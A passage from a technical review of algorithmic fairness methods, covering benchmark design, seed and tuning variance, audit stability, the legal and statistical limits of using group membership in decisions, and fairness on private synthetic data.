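Intervention stage is also confounded with fairness definition. None of the four pre-processing methods can target equal opportunity, so a poor result on equal opportunity doesn't show that pre-processing is unsuited to it. Only the fairret methods can handle parallel groups directly, so it is hard to tell whether any advantage they have comes from that ability or from fairret's other strengths.

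These overlaps matter more for general advice, such as "use in-processing if you need scores", than for a practitioner choosing among these ten methods, who only needs to know which one works.

### Tuning and selection

The underlying model is always a fully connected neural network. For each dataset, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024, *Supplementary material*) chose the network size, learning rate, batch size and training time that worked best on validation data with no fairness method applied. They then used these values for every method.

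This prevents a method from winning just because it uses a better type of model, which was Cruz and Hardt's second complaint about earlier comparisons. But it may favour methods that don't change training. Error Parity adjusts the outputs of the same network that the researchers tuned, whereas LAFTR adds a second network and might need a different learning rate.

The fixed network also makes ABCFair a limited test of Cruz and Hardt's claim. Cruz and Hardt set thresholds on the most accurate of many models, whereas ABCFair applies Error Parity only to its one neural network, even if gradient boosting would have been more accurate.

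Fairness strength is the one setting that varies by method. Every method has five standard strengths, but for the task of predicting public health insurance, Defrance and colleagues added two to six more by hand to fill gaps in their tables. Prevalence Sampling therefore had seven attempts and LAFTR eleven. More attempts give a method more chances to get below a limit and to get a lucky result.

Luck matters because the selection appears to use test data. Defrance and colleagues average test results over five seeds and take the best one below the limit, and they don't describe choosing the strength on validation data. A real bank has to choose a strength before it knows how the model will perform on new applicants. Cruz and Hardt avoided this problem by selecting on validation data.

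The effect is probably small on datasets this large. Many of the published averages have a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. If ten runs were equally good and independent, with errors this large, the best-scoring run would look about 0.15 points better than it was. That is too small to explain ten-point gaps between methods, but the leading methods are often within 0.2 points of each other, so their order isn't reliable. Measured violations are also noisy, particularly for small intersectional groups, so a model may stay within a limit on the test data and exceed it in use.

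### Limits and later responses

Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that ten methods and six tabular datasets are not enough to confirm their observations. They add that the benchmark takes many runs, that they ignore how a method treats people within the same group, and that a technical view of fairness can't address all of its social aspects. They leave causal definitions of fairness to future work.

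The four choices also don't cover everything an application may require. A bank with money for 600 loans can't use a model that becomes fairer by approving 700, but ABCFair doesn't hold the number of approvals constant.

The paper's evidence is also narrower than the benchmark's scope suggests. The results could fill 98 tables, one for each combination of dataset, label type, fairness definition and output type. The paper contains three, all for the public health insurance task, and the rest are available with the code. Those three tables show that the setting can change the ranking on one dataset. They can't show that the setting matters more than the dataset, although that would be the best reason to stop ranking methods by dataset. Simson and colleagues give some reason for doubt, because they found that rankings changed considerably across their 136 scenarios. They also list ABCFair among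 comparisons that, in their view, often rely on a narrow and inconsistent choice of datasets.

Tan and colleagues object that ABCFair's fixed hyperparameters limit its scalability and "may misrepresent method performance". This is fair for the network's hyperparameters, and Exponentiated Gradient's low accuracy on hard decisions may be an example. But Tan and colleagues overlook the variation in fairness strength, and they did not rerun ABCFair with better tuning to see whether the rankings would change. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern about benchmarks in general. A single setup can favour some methods, because methods respond differently to hyperparameters, random seeds and feature selection, yet researchers often assume that a uniform setup is fair to all of them.

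In their 2025 summary for the European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, Defrance and colleagues repeat that performance can depend strongly on how the problem was framed. In *BiMi Sheets*, they and two other colleagues argue that algorithmic biases are specific to the domain, task and model. They warn of a "portability trap", in which people apply a solution from one context in another where it doesn't fit. They also say that the many design choices behind each method make benchmarking difficult.

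Other researchers seem to cite ABCFair more than they use it. Defrance and colleagues' GitHub repository for the benchmark has three stars and no forks, which are copies that other developers make to build on. People can download code without starring or forking it, but there is little sign so far that anyone has added the post-processing methods and separate tuning that the benchmark lacks.

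## The case that tuning and chance explain most differences

The leading methods in ABCFair often finish within 0.2 points of each other, and another set of random seeds could reverse their order. Some researchers think many rankings of fairness methods have this problem, and that a method often comes first because someone tuned its hyperparameters more carefully or because the data split happened to favour it.

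Results vary by chance with the random seed and with how people are split between the training and test data. Repeating a run with new seeds and splits averages out this variation, but it doesn't fix poor tuning.

### Early evidence from repeated runs

In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) ran nine experiments on data about income, credit, reoffending, health and other subjects. They applied reweighing, equalized odds post-processing and a more general post-processing method of their own to random forests, and repeated each experiment on 100 train-test splits. The same method on the same dataset could make a model fairer on one split and less fair on another. They attribute this to overfitting, in which a method that fully removes a fairness violation from the training data also fits chance patterns in that sample, so some of the violation returns in new data.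 Correcting only part of the violation sometimes gave fairer results on new data than correcting all of it.

Han, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *FFB*, short for Fair Fairness Benchmark, ran 45,079 experiments on in-processing methods. They also trained unconstrained models on ten combinations of split and seed, to see how much the starting violation varies. These are some of their results, with standard deviations:

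| Dataset, compared by gender | People | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 75.4% ± 2.0 | 7.4 points ± 4.4 |
| Adult (census income) | 45,222 | 85.4% ± 0.3 | 16.7 points ± 0.7 |
| American Community Survey income | 195,665 | 82.3% ± 0.1 | 9.1 points ± 0.3 |

On the German data, halving the gap would move it by less than one standard deviation. The census survey is about 196 times larger and its gap varies about 14 times less, as expected from the square-root rule for sampling error. Chance therefore explains rankings on small datasets much better than it explains those in Cruz and Hardt or ABCFair, which mostly use very large datasets.

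Han and colleagues also tracked models during training. On tabular and image data, fairness varied more between runs than accuracy did, so a benchmark's result can depend on when training stops. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to guess a person's group from the predictions, was especially unstable, and its strength setting gave little control over the outcome. Most other methods responded to their strength settings as intended. One of them, HSIC, which penalises statistical dependence between the predictions and the sensitive feature, had the best overall trade-off.

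Group averages can also hide instability in the decisions about individuals. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on random resamples of the same training data and checked how often they agreed about each person. If B₀ models say no and B₁ say yes, out of B in total, the self-consistency for that person is

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

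Each person's score is the probability that two randomly chosen models make the same prediction for them. It is 1 if all the models agree, and about 0.5 if 51 predict one outcome and 50 predict the other. With random forests on the COMPAS data, about half of the people in the test set scored below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models differed from the majority. For nearly a quarter, the models were split almost evenly.

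Cooper and colleagues conclude that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair without any fairness method once this arbitrariness is taken into account. If so, a method that seems to remove a violation may only be correcting a chance result of one training run. Their argument mainly concerns error rates, though. Accounting for arbitrariness would not remove a gap in approval rates that exists because one group repays more often in the recorded data.

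### NH-Fair: tuning every method

Tan and colleagues tested the importance of tuning with NH-Fair, a benchmark for "fairness without harm". It has seven image datasets: four of faces and people, two of skin conditions, and one of birds against land or water backgrounds. They compared a tuned unconstrained model with 13 other methods, some designed for fairness and some for general use. Each method was given 100 to 200 hyperparameter searches per dataset, and the study took more than 10,000 GPU hours.

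With their selected unconstrained model as the baseline, they sorted the models from every other method into four zones:

- **Optimal:** both groups do better than under the unconstrained model.
- **Sub-optimal:** the disadvantaged group gains and the advantaged group loses.
- **Degradation:** both groups lose.
- **Unwanted:** the advantaged group gains and the disadvantaged group loses.

They took a model from the best available zone and never chose one from the unwanted zone. In the optimal and sub-optimal zones, they picked the model with the smallest accuracy gap. In the degradation zone, they picked the one closest to the unconstrained model, because even a model that guesses at random would have a very small gap. For the two medical datasets, they used AUROC instead of accuracy.

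The choice of model relied on validation data. By their count, the selected model stayed in the same zone on test data in 49 of 90 combinations of method and dataset. One method, DFR, retrains only the last layer of a network on group-balanced data. It seemed to help both groups on all seven datasets when measured on validation data, but on only two when measured on test data.

LAFTR had the highest average accuracy of any method on Facet, a dataset of photos of people, but its lead could be due to chance. It averaged 70.7% over five runs, against 67.6% for the unconstrained model. LAFTR's standard deviation was 7.5 points, and the unconstrained model's was 0.4. The standard error of LAFTR's average is 7.5/√5, or about 3.4 points, which is larger than its 3.1-point lead over the unconstrained model.

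Ordinary training choices affected results about as much as fairness methods did. Tan and colleagues varied the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights), the batch size and the size of the network. The optimizer caused the largest variation in 23 of 35 combinations of dataset and measure. On the bird images, switching the unconstrained model's optimizer from SGD to Adagrad raised accuracy for the worse-served group from 83.7% to 87.1%. GroupDRO, a method designed to protect the worst-off group, reached 84.5%. The main search did not include Adagrad, so the unconstrained model could have performed better in the comparison.

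They compared methods across datasets with a Friedman test, which checks whether average ranks differ more than expected by chance, followed by a Nemenyi test for pairs of methods. They concluded that most fairness methods do not significantly outperform a well-tuned unconstrained model. But the tests have little power here, because with 13 models and seven datasets, two average ranks must differ by about 6.9 places to be significant at the 5% level. The tests could easily miss moderate differences, so they can't show that the methods are equally good.

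### Gains from data augmentation

The most consistent method in NH-Fair was RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations to the training images and doesn't use group labels. Tan and colleagues placed it in the optimal zone on both the validation and test data of all seven datasets. It raised accuracy or AUROC by 0.15 to 1.6 points, and they recommend trying it before specialised fairness methods.

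Their own standard of evidence weakens part of this recommendation. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos, accuracy rose by 0.15 points, from 86.57% to 86.72%, which is less than the standard deviation of nearly 0.2 for each model. The gain of 1.6 points on FairFace, another face dataset, is much larger than the noise. RandAugment usually raised accuracy for both groups, but the gap between them narrowed on only two datasets and widened slightly on the other five.

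### Vision-language models

A larger model trained on more varied data might make fairness methods unnecessary. Tan and colleagues tested this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and gave them no training on the tasks. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. These are averages over five datasets for the smallest and largest version in each family:

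| Family | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Accuracy gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 → 34 | 68.2% → 70.8% | 3.9 → 7.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 → 72 | 77.4% → 78.4% | 2.9 → 3.4 points |
| Gemma 3 | 4 → 27 | 67.3% → 75.8% | 10.5 → 3.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 → 90 | 74.5% → 76.0% | 10.1 → 11.1 points |

The larger version was more accurate in every model family, but the gap shrank only for Gemma 3. Choosing a different family usually mattered more than choosing a larger model.

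Prompts work a little like hyperparameters. When asked whether the person in a CelebA photo was "wavy-haired", the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had a gap of 1.8 points between men and women. A prompt to classify the hair texture as wavy or non-wavy raised its accuracy from 66% to 75% but widened the gap to 23.6 points. Most models were more consistent, but a ranking based on a single prompt could have badly misplaced Gemma 3.

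### How to compare a gap with a rerun baseline

A rerun baseline shows how much a result changes when someone repeats the same comparison with a new seed. Suppose the bank from the lending example tests three methods, U, V and W, with five seeds. Each seed produces a new split, which all three methods share. Every run stays within the bank's limit on unfairness, so the bank ranks the methods by accuracy:

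| Seed | U | V | W | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.9% | 78.4% | 76.3% | U |
| 2 | 78.3% | 78.0% | 75.8% | U |
| 3 | 78.6% | 78.7% | 76.4% | V |
| 4 | 78.1% | 78.2% | 75.9% | V |
| 5 | 78.6% | 78.2% | 76.1% | U |
| Average | 78.5% | 78.3% | 76.1% | U |

The bank can check these results in four steps:

1. It compares U and V seed by seed. U's average lead is 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.55, so there may be no real difference.
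2. It counts how often the winner changes between seeds. Five seeds make ten pairs, and the winner differs in six of them, so the rerun baseline is 60%.
3. It changes one part of the problem setting, such as the fairness definition, and repeats the runs with the same seeds. Suppose the winner changes for two of the five seeds, or 40%. That sounds like a large effect, but merely rerunning the comparison changes the winner more often.
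4. It checks W, which loses to V by 2.1 to 2.3 points with every seed. Chance is a poor explanation for that, so the bank can drop W.

One weakness of step 3 is that the 40% comes from runs on the same people, while the 60% comes from runs on different people, which adds variation. A stricter baseline would keep the split fixed and change only the randomness in training. If U won all of those reruns, the baseline would be 0% and the 40% would look like a real effect.

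### Tomar's audit study

Tomar used a rerun baseline to study fairness audits, in which an auditor compares several methods and recommends one. He wanted to know how much the recommendation changes when some people's race and sex are missing from the data.

He used four tasks from the American Community Survey: predicting income, employment, public health insurance and change of address. For each task he made 28 splits. In 25 of them the test data came from a state that the model had not trained on, and in the other three it came from later years. With five seeds, this gave 4 × 28 × 5 = 560 clusters, each a combination of task, split and seed.

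The auditor in his study chooses among an unconstrained model, reweighing, group-specific thresholds for equalized odds, and two methods that create new training records by blending existing ones. Each of four selection rules yields one recommended method per cluster. One is the rule with an accuracy floor described earlier, and the others are based on the smallest demographic parity gap, the smallest equalized odds gap across intersectional groups, or the highest accuracy for the worst-off group.

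Tomar then hid group labels from the methods in ten ways, leaving between 0% and 80% of them visible, but used the full labels for evaluation. The recommended method changed in 37.3% of the 22,400 comparisons. For the rerun baseline, he compared pairs of seeds with all labels visible, and the recommendation changed 53.8% of the time. This baseline rate was 66.7% for the rule with the accuracy floor and 33.6% for the demographic parity rule.

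This comparison is uneven in the same way as the bank's. Tomar kept the seed and the sampled people fixed when he hid labels, but changing the seed also changed which people the audit sampled. He calls this the main threat to his result and claims only that hiding labels changes recommendations less than rerunning the whole audit does. If every run used the same people, the baseline would be lower, and some label-hiding scenarios might exceed it.

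The 53.8% baseline is below the 80% rate at which two random picks from five methods would differ, so it doesn't mean the recommendations were random. Some of the changes also made little practical difference, because several candidates were nearly identical. Reweighing, for example, changed average accuracy by only 0.01 points. When Tomar counted only cases in which each audit's chosen method led by at least one point, hiding labels changed the recommendation 18.1% of the time.

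In the extreme case with no visible labels, the rate was 60.2%, the only one above the baseline. But without labels, reweighing and one of the blending methods produce the same results as the unconstrained model. The audit broke such ties alphabetically, so some of the changes it counted were only changes of name. Counting identical models as one lowered the rate to 43.7%.

The choice of tasks may also have made the results less stable. Han and colleagues consider three of the four tasks unsuitable for testing fairness methods, because an unconstrained model shows too little bias on them when race has only two categories. Tomar, however, used more detailed racial groups, which tend to show larger gaps.

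### Subgroup harm and its baseline

Tomar also asked whether methods that reduce a race or sex gap harm intersectional groups. He took every case in which a method reduced one of these gaps by at least one percentage point compared with the unconstrained model. He then checked whether the matching intersectional gap grew by at least one point or accuracy for the worst-off intersectional group fell by at least half a point.

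Group-specific thresholds failed this check in 94.2% of their 15,147 apparent improvements. This is weaker evidence against thresholds than it seems, because even rerunning the unconstrained model often fails the check. When two such runs differed only in their seed and one looked fairer by race or sex, that run failed 55.0% of the time. The check is very sensitive because many intersectional groups are small. Where accuracy fell, the worst-off group typically had about 140 people in the test data, so one extra error would lower its accuracy by 0.7 points.

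| Cases included | Failure rate for thresholds | Rerun baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All apparent improvements | 94.2% | 55.0% |
| The same, with balanced accuracy for the worst-off group | 74.6% | 50.2% |
| Only models within one point of the unconstrained model's accuracy | 61.7% | 55.0% |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, is arguably the better measure here because the threshold tool optimised it, whereas the other methods optimised plain accuracy. The last row matters most for an auditor who requires a minimum accuracy. Only 256 of the 15,147 cases qualified, and the 95% confidence interval for their failure rate runs from 53.5% to 70.1%, which includes the baseline.

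The threshold models that failed the accuracy floor were substantially less accurate, but the loss wasn't concentrated in one subgroup. On average, thresholds lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both for the whole population and for the worst-off intersectional group. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 points for that group. Tomar calls this levelling down, meaning that the model becomes more equal by getting worse for everyone. One subgroup effect did exceed its baseline. Among the failures with falling accuracy, a different group became the worst off in 73.4% of cases, compared with 58.4% for reruns.

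These losses show how much performance can suffer under group-specific thresholds when the constraint is strict, there are many groups and the objective is not plain accuracy. They don't refute Cruz and Hardt, who allowed some disparity and chose thresholds for plain accuracy.

### Differences that chance can't explain

Chance can decide the order of methods that perform about equally well, but not whether a method suits the task. Tan and colleagues have no result for the threshold tool OxonFair on FairFace because the task has seven classes and the tool handles only two, a limit that a new seed or extra tuning wouldn't remove.

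In four of the nine experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, none of the three methods reached the target of perfect fairness across 100 splits. An unlucky split is not a plausible explanation for this, but better tuning might have helped, since the experiments used random forests with default settings.

Some differences in NH-Fair are also far too large to be noise. On CelebA, the unconstrained model had a demographic parity gap of 32.8 points (standard deviation 0.7). MCDP, which adds a fairness penalty during training, reduced the gap to 6.9 points (standard deviation 2.2), but accuracy fell from 86.6% to 80.3%. This is a poor result under NH-Fair's selection rule, which is based on accuracy for each group. But someone who must keep the gap below 10 points could use MCDP and not the unconstrained model.

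Tomar's study found a similar contrast. Thresholds reduced the equalized odds gap across intersectional groups by an average of 8.7 points, while the other three methods changed it by less than half a point. Someone who needs a large reduction would choose thresholds, but they would almost always be rejected if accuracy can't fall by more than one point. The choice of method here depends far more on which requirement applies than on the random seed.

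A difference in stability can itself be a good reason to prefer one method over another. A bank that can train only one model takes a bigger risk with adversarial debiasing than with a method that gives similar results every time, even if the two methods' average results are the same. An average over many seeds doesn't show this difference, so a benchmark should report the spread as well.

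## When the method can intervene and who has the group data

A user may be unable to run the best-ranked method because they have no access to the training data or the model, or because they know S for past cases but not for new applicants. Benchmarks usually sort methods by intervention stage alone, which hides the fact that two methods at the same stage can need very different information about S.

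### What each method requires

In this table, "past cases" are the records for training a model or setting its cutoffs.

| Type of method | What the user must control | Needs S for past cases? | Needs S at decision time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing by reweighing or resampling | Training data | Yes | No |
| Pre-processing that edits features group by group | Training data and new applicants' inputs | Yes | Yes |
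| In-processing with a penalty or constraint | Training procedure | Yes | Only if the model takes S as an input |
| Post-processing with group-specific thresholds | Scores and final decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Group-blind post-processing | Scores, final decisions and applicants' features | Yes | No |

The second row is easy to overlook. One example is the Disparate Impact Remover, a pre-processing method benchmarked in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025). It shifts each group's feature values towards a common distribution and keeps everyone's rank within their own group. A model trained on repaired values needs repaired inputs, so the bank has to know each applicant's group to find their rank within it.

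In-processing doesn't always require access to the training algorithm's internals. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* introduced exponentiated gradient, which needs only a training algorithm that accepts different penalties for different errors. The user can treat that algorithm as a black box and doesn't have to give it S or the fairness definition.

A statistics office that publishes data for others to use can only pre-process the data, and reweighing could reveal the group membership it wants to protect. In the lending example, every record of a group B repayer has a weight of 1.4 and no other record does, so anyone who sees that weight knows the borrower is in group B. The office could instead publish a sample drawn in proportion to the weights, although people may still be able to infer the group from other features.

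A company that buys a closed model can only post-process. It needs the model's scores and its own sample of past cases with outcomes and S. If the vendor supplies only yes-or-no decisions, the company can't move a cutoff and can only change some decisions at random within each group. Post-processing fails in this situation in Woodworth and colleagues' first counterexample.

A lender that may not use group membership in its decisions can still intervene at any stage. It can reweigh the data, train with a fairness penalty or use group-blind post-processing. It can't use group-specific thresholds, the method that did best in Cruz and Hardt's tests.

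### Legal limits on using S

US law is especially explicit about job tests. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to adjust scores or set different cutoffs on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Group-specific thresholds closely fit that description. People may disagree about whether a particular hiring algorithm counts as a test, but an employer that sets a different cutoff for each race takes an obvious legal risk.

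Loans fall under a different statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, cite the US Supreme Court's ban on using race in college admissions as a reason to study decisions made without S.

In the European Union, it can be difficult even to hold the group data. Data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for credit scoring of individuals. These providers may process such data only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised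 data, would be inadequate. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

This exception belongs to the Act's rules on training, validation and test data, so it doesn't obviously allow a bank to use ethnicity in each loan decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, so anyone relying on it would need to check which version is in force.

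### What a decision-maker loses without S

Researchers call a rule group-aware if it takes S as an input and group-blind if it doesn't. In the lending example, the unconstrained model M0 approves 520 of 800 applicants in group A and 80 of 200 in group B. A bank that knows S can reach demographic parity with a group-aware rule that approves 50 more people from group B, which raises that group's approval rate from 40% to 65%, the same as group A's.

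A bank that doesn't know S has to guess from other features which rejected applicants belong to group B. Suppose half of the applicants it picks this way are in group B. If it closes the gap only by adding approvals, it has to approve about 133 more people, and both groups end up at 73%. If the features don't help predict group among the rejected applicants, only 30% of the people it picks will be from group B, because that is group B's share of all rejections. The gap then closes only when the bank has approved everyone.

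Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, asked what the most accurate rule looks like at a given level of fairness. The conclusion in their preprint, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), is that the best rule compares the probability of a positive outcome with a cutoff that can differ from person to person. Hou and Zhang's version, rearranged here for demographic parity between two groups, is to approve an applicant with features x if

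P(Y = 1 | x) > 1/2 + (λ/2) × [P(A | x) / P(A) − P(B | x) / P(B)]

P(A) and P(B) are the groups' shares of the population, and P(A | x) and P(B | x) are the probabilities that this applicant belongs to each group. The number λ sets the strength of the correction, and at λ = 0 everyone's cutoff is 0.5.

If the bank knows S, one of the two group probabilities is 1 and the other is 0, so only two cutoffs remain, one for each group. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) describes the group-aware setting in the same way, as a special case of the group-blind one. For the bank's groups and λ = 0.04, the rounded cutoffs are:

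| Applicant | Probability of group B, judged by features | Group-aware cutoff | Group-blind cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, typical features | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Group A, features more common in group B | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Group B, typical features | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Group B, features more common in group A | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The group-blind rule helps people who resemble group B, whether or not they belong to it. For this reason, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, criticise methods that use S in training but leave it out of the final model. When other features correlate with S, such a model still indirectly treats the groups differently. When those features only partly reveal group membership, the model also discriminates among members of the same group. In the table, two members of group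 B have cutoffs of 0.41 and 0.51.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives an example from university admissions. A group-blind model could equalise admission rates for men and women by favouring applicants to sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction. Applicants in machine learning, including women, would be less likely to get in.

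The lender could instead remove every feature that correlates strongly with S. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls this suppression. Suppression makes it harder to treat applicants differently by group indirectly, but it may also discard information about who repays.

Lipton and colleagues' remaining objection is that group-blind methods generally give a worse trade-off between accuracy and parity in outcomes. The best group-blind rule can't beat the best group-aware one, because a bank that knows S can ignore it. How much accuracy is lost to fairness also depends on how closely Y and S align, according to Menon and Williamson's preprint. If repayment hardly differs between groups, even a strict fairness limit may reduce accuracy only slightly.

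Hou and Zhang show that learning the rule from limited data can reduce accuracy further. They study equal opportunity with two groups and a maximum gap α in true positive rates. With S available, λ stays below 1 however small α becomes. Without S, λ grows in proportion to 1/α for some populations, so halving the permitted gap doubles the correction. A larger λ magnifies errors in the estimated probabilities, and the group-blind rule also depends on an estimate of each person's group. Under a very strict limit, these errors can leave the model with little predictive value.

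These are worst-case results. If an applicant's features reveal S almost perfectly, the two kinds of rule make nearly the same decisions, so the loss is small. But a lender in that position is effectively using S, which the law or its own policy may have been meant to prevent.

### Post-processing without S at decision time

Some post-processing methods don't need S for new applicants, although the best-known kind, group-specific thresholds, does. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve post-processing methods, five of which work without S for new applicants. Two of those five work only with a particular type of model, one with logistic regression and the other with neural networks.

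Their own method, RBMD, trains a small neural network to correct an existing model. It converts the old score R into log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), which are positive above 0.5 and negative below, multiplies them by a ratio that depends on the applicant's features, and converts the result back into a score. For example, a rejected applicant with a score of 0.4 has log-odds of −0.41. A ratio of −0.5 changes this to 0.20, which is a score of 0.55, and the applicant gets the loan. As in adversarial debiasing, the training makes it hard for a second network to guess S, in this case from the corrected scores. A penalty keeps the ratios close to 1 so that few decisions change.

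Di Gennaro and colleagues tested RBMD for demographic parity by race on COMPAS and a law school dataset. RBMD outperformed an existing group-blind method on the law school data and matched it on COMPAS. A version of that method that uses S at decision time did better than RBMD on both datasets, as the theory predicts. But RBMD changed fewer of the original decisions than the competing methods did at similar levels of accuracy and fairness.

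Keeping the number of changed decisions small matters to a company whose experts have already checked the old model. In *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a fixed number of changes, making only one kind of change gets closest to demographic parity. The bank can add 50 approvals in group B or withdraw 200 in group A, and mixing the two has no advantage. Choosing those changes directly requires S, so their practical method, COMMOD, uses a learned approximation that needs S only during training.

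Hou and Zhang's post-processing method works with or without S at decision time. The group-blind version has three steps:

1. On training data, estimate each person's probability of a positive outcome and of belonging to each group.
2. On separate data with S, increase λ until the measured gap falls below α minus a safety margin.
3. Apply the resulting rule to new applicants using only their features.

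They compared it with two other group-blind methods on simulated data, with 1,000 people for training, 1,000 for setting λ and 100 repetitions. These are the results for a maximum gap of 0.08 in true positive rates:

| Method | Average gap | 95th percentile of the gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Zhang's method | 0.043 | 0.091 | 31.2% |
| Fair plug-in rule | 0.097 | 0.202 | 27.2% |
| Modification with bias scores | 0.082 | 0.157 | 27.8% |

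The best possible group-blind rule would have an error rate of 26.3%. Hou and Zhang's method keeps the gap small much more reliably than the plug-in rule, but it makes about four more errors per 100 people.

Its formal guarantee is less useful at this scale. The safety margin in the proof is so wide that a limit of 0.10 would require more than 50 million people with positive outcomes in each of two equal groups. Hou and Zhang recognise that the margin may be too conservative and use a much smaller one in their experiments. The evidence for ordinary sample sizes therefore comes from the simulations, not the theorem.

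When a user may use S, group-aware post-processing can do more. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) combine group-specific thresholds with some randomness. On COMPAS and census income data, their method approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision at the same time, with close to the smallest possible loss of accuracy.

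Some organisations have no record of S even for past cases. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) estimates S from clusters in the other features, then trains with a fairness constraint based on the estimate. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) lets the algorithm learn its own groups. Its theorem puts an upper bound on the loss from not knowing S, which depends on how much the learned groups' data differ from the real groups' data. But a bank without S can't measure that difference, so it would still need S for at least a test sample to tell whether it has reduced unfairness between races or between some other groups.

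### Why balanced training data can leave predictions unbalanced

In principle, pre-processing suits the data publisher and the lender, but it often fails to reach parity. Defrance and colleagues report that the pre-processing methods in ABCFair "struggle to ever obtain very low fairness violations", even at high strengths. On soft scores with demographic parity as the target, Learning Fair Representations did meet the strictest limits for intersectional and parallel groups, but with an AUROC of only 63.0%, compared with 81.2% for the unconstrained model.

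Most in-processing methods have the same weakness as pre-processing. For hard decisions and parallel groups, only exponentiated gradient and group-specific thresholds reduced the violation below 0.30. No pre-processing method did, and neither did four of the five in-processing methods.

Oldfield and colleagues' benchmark, FairPrep, measures fairness in both the training data and the predictions. Reweighing the training data reduced the gap in positive labels between groups from 19.5 points to zero in the Adult census dataset, and also eliminated it in COMPAS and the German credit data. The researchers then trained a logistic regression on the reweighed Adult data and tried every cutoff from 0.01 to 0.99. Most gaps in the predictions were smaller than before reweighing, with similar balanced accuracy, but they didn't vanish, and the measure based on error rates still fluctuated with the cutoff.

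An invented example shows how a gap can return. Suppose the bank reweighs its data so that both groups have a repayment rate of 70%, then trains a model that sees only whether income is high or low:

| | Share of group A | Repaid, group A | Share of group B | Repaid, group B | Repaid, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 75% | 80% | 25% | 85% | 80% |
| Low income | 25% | 40% | 75% | 65% | 51% |
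| All | 100% | 70% | 100% | 70% | 70% |

The model gives everyone with a high income a score of 0.80 and everyone else 0.51. With a cutoff of 0.6, the bank approves only the high-income applicants, who make up 75% of group A and 25% of group B. The weights balanced repayment between the groups as a whole but didn't change the difference in their incomes, so the approval rates still differ.

The opposite mistake is to balance the labels by making them useless. In FairPrep, Learning Fair Representations reduced the share of positive labels in COMPAS from 53% to 3%, and in the German credit data it made every label positive. Labeling everyone a good borrower satisfies demographic parity, but a bank can't use those labels to learn to tell good borrowers from bad ones.

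FairPrep's training-data measures can also miss a method's effects. The Disparate Impact Remover seemed to have no effect on these measures, but it edits features, and they are based mainly on labels. Judging whether it worked requires checking the model's predictions, and Oldfield and colleagues published prediction results only for reweighing, on one dataset with one type of model.

### Private synthetic data

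A data publisher may have to protect privacy as well as fairness. It can release synthetic records, which imitate the statistical patterns of real ones, and add noise to satisfy differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the output, and the privacy budget ε sets that limit. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, which is a change of at most about 5% when ε = 0.05. A larger ε requires less noise but gives people less protection.

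Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested which stage works best on such data. They used Adult, COMPAS, census income data from Utah and an artificial dataset with built-in bias, each with 5,050 to 47,621 people. They tried twelve privacy budgets from 0.05 to 20, three types of classifier and 20 random seeds.

Post-processing gave the most stable trade-offs, and reweighing was the steadiest pre-processing method. Learning Fair Representations nearly eliminated some gaps but lost much more accuracy, and on COMPAS the data it produced sometimes contained only one outcome, so training failed. The two in-processing methods kept accuracy close to that of a model trained on the same private data without a fairness method, but exponentiated gradient reduced the gaps only moderately, and grid search hardly reduced them at all.

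Angelozzi and Arcolezi think in-processing gained less because it has to learn the fairness correction from features and labels that the noise has distorted. Post-processing starts from the model's predictions, which still contain useful information, and changes only the decisions.

In the main experiment, the post-processing methods could use real records to set their corrections, while the other methods used only synthetic ones. This difference could have explained the whole advantage of post-processing, so Angelozzi and Arcolezi repeated the test with private data for the corrections too. The post-processing methods still performed better. Tuning the in-processing methods improved some results but didn't change the overall ranking.

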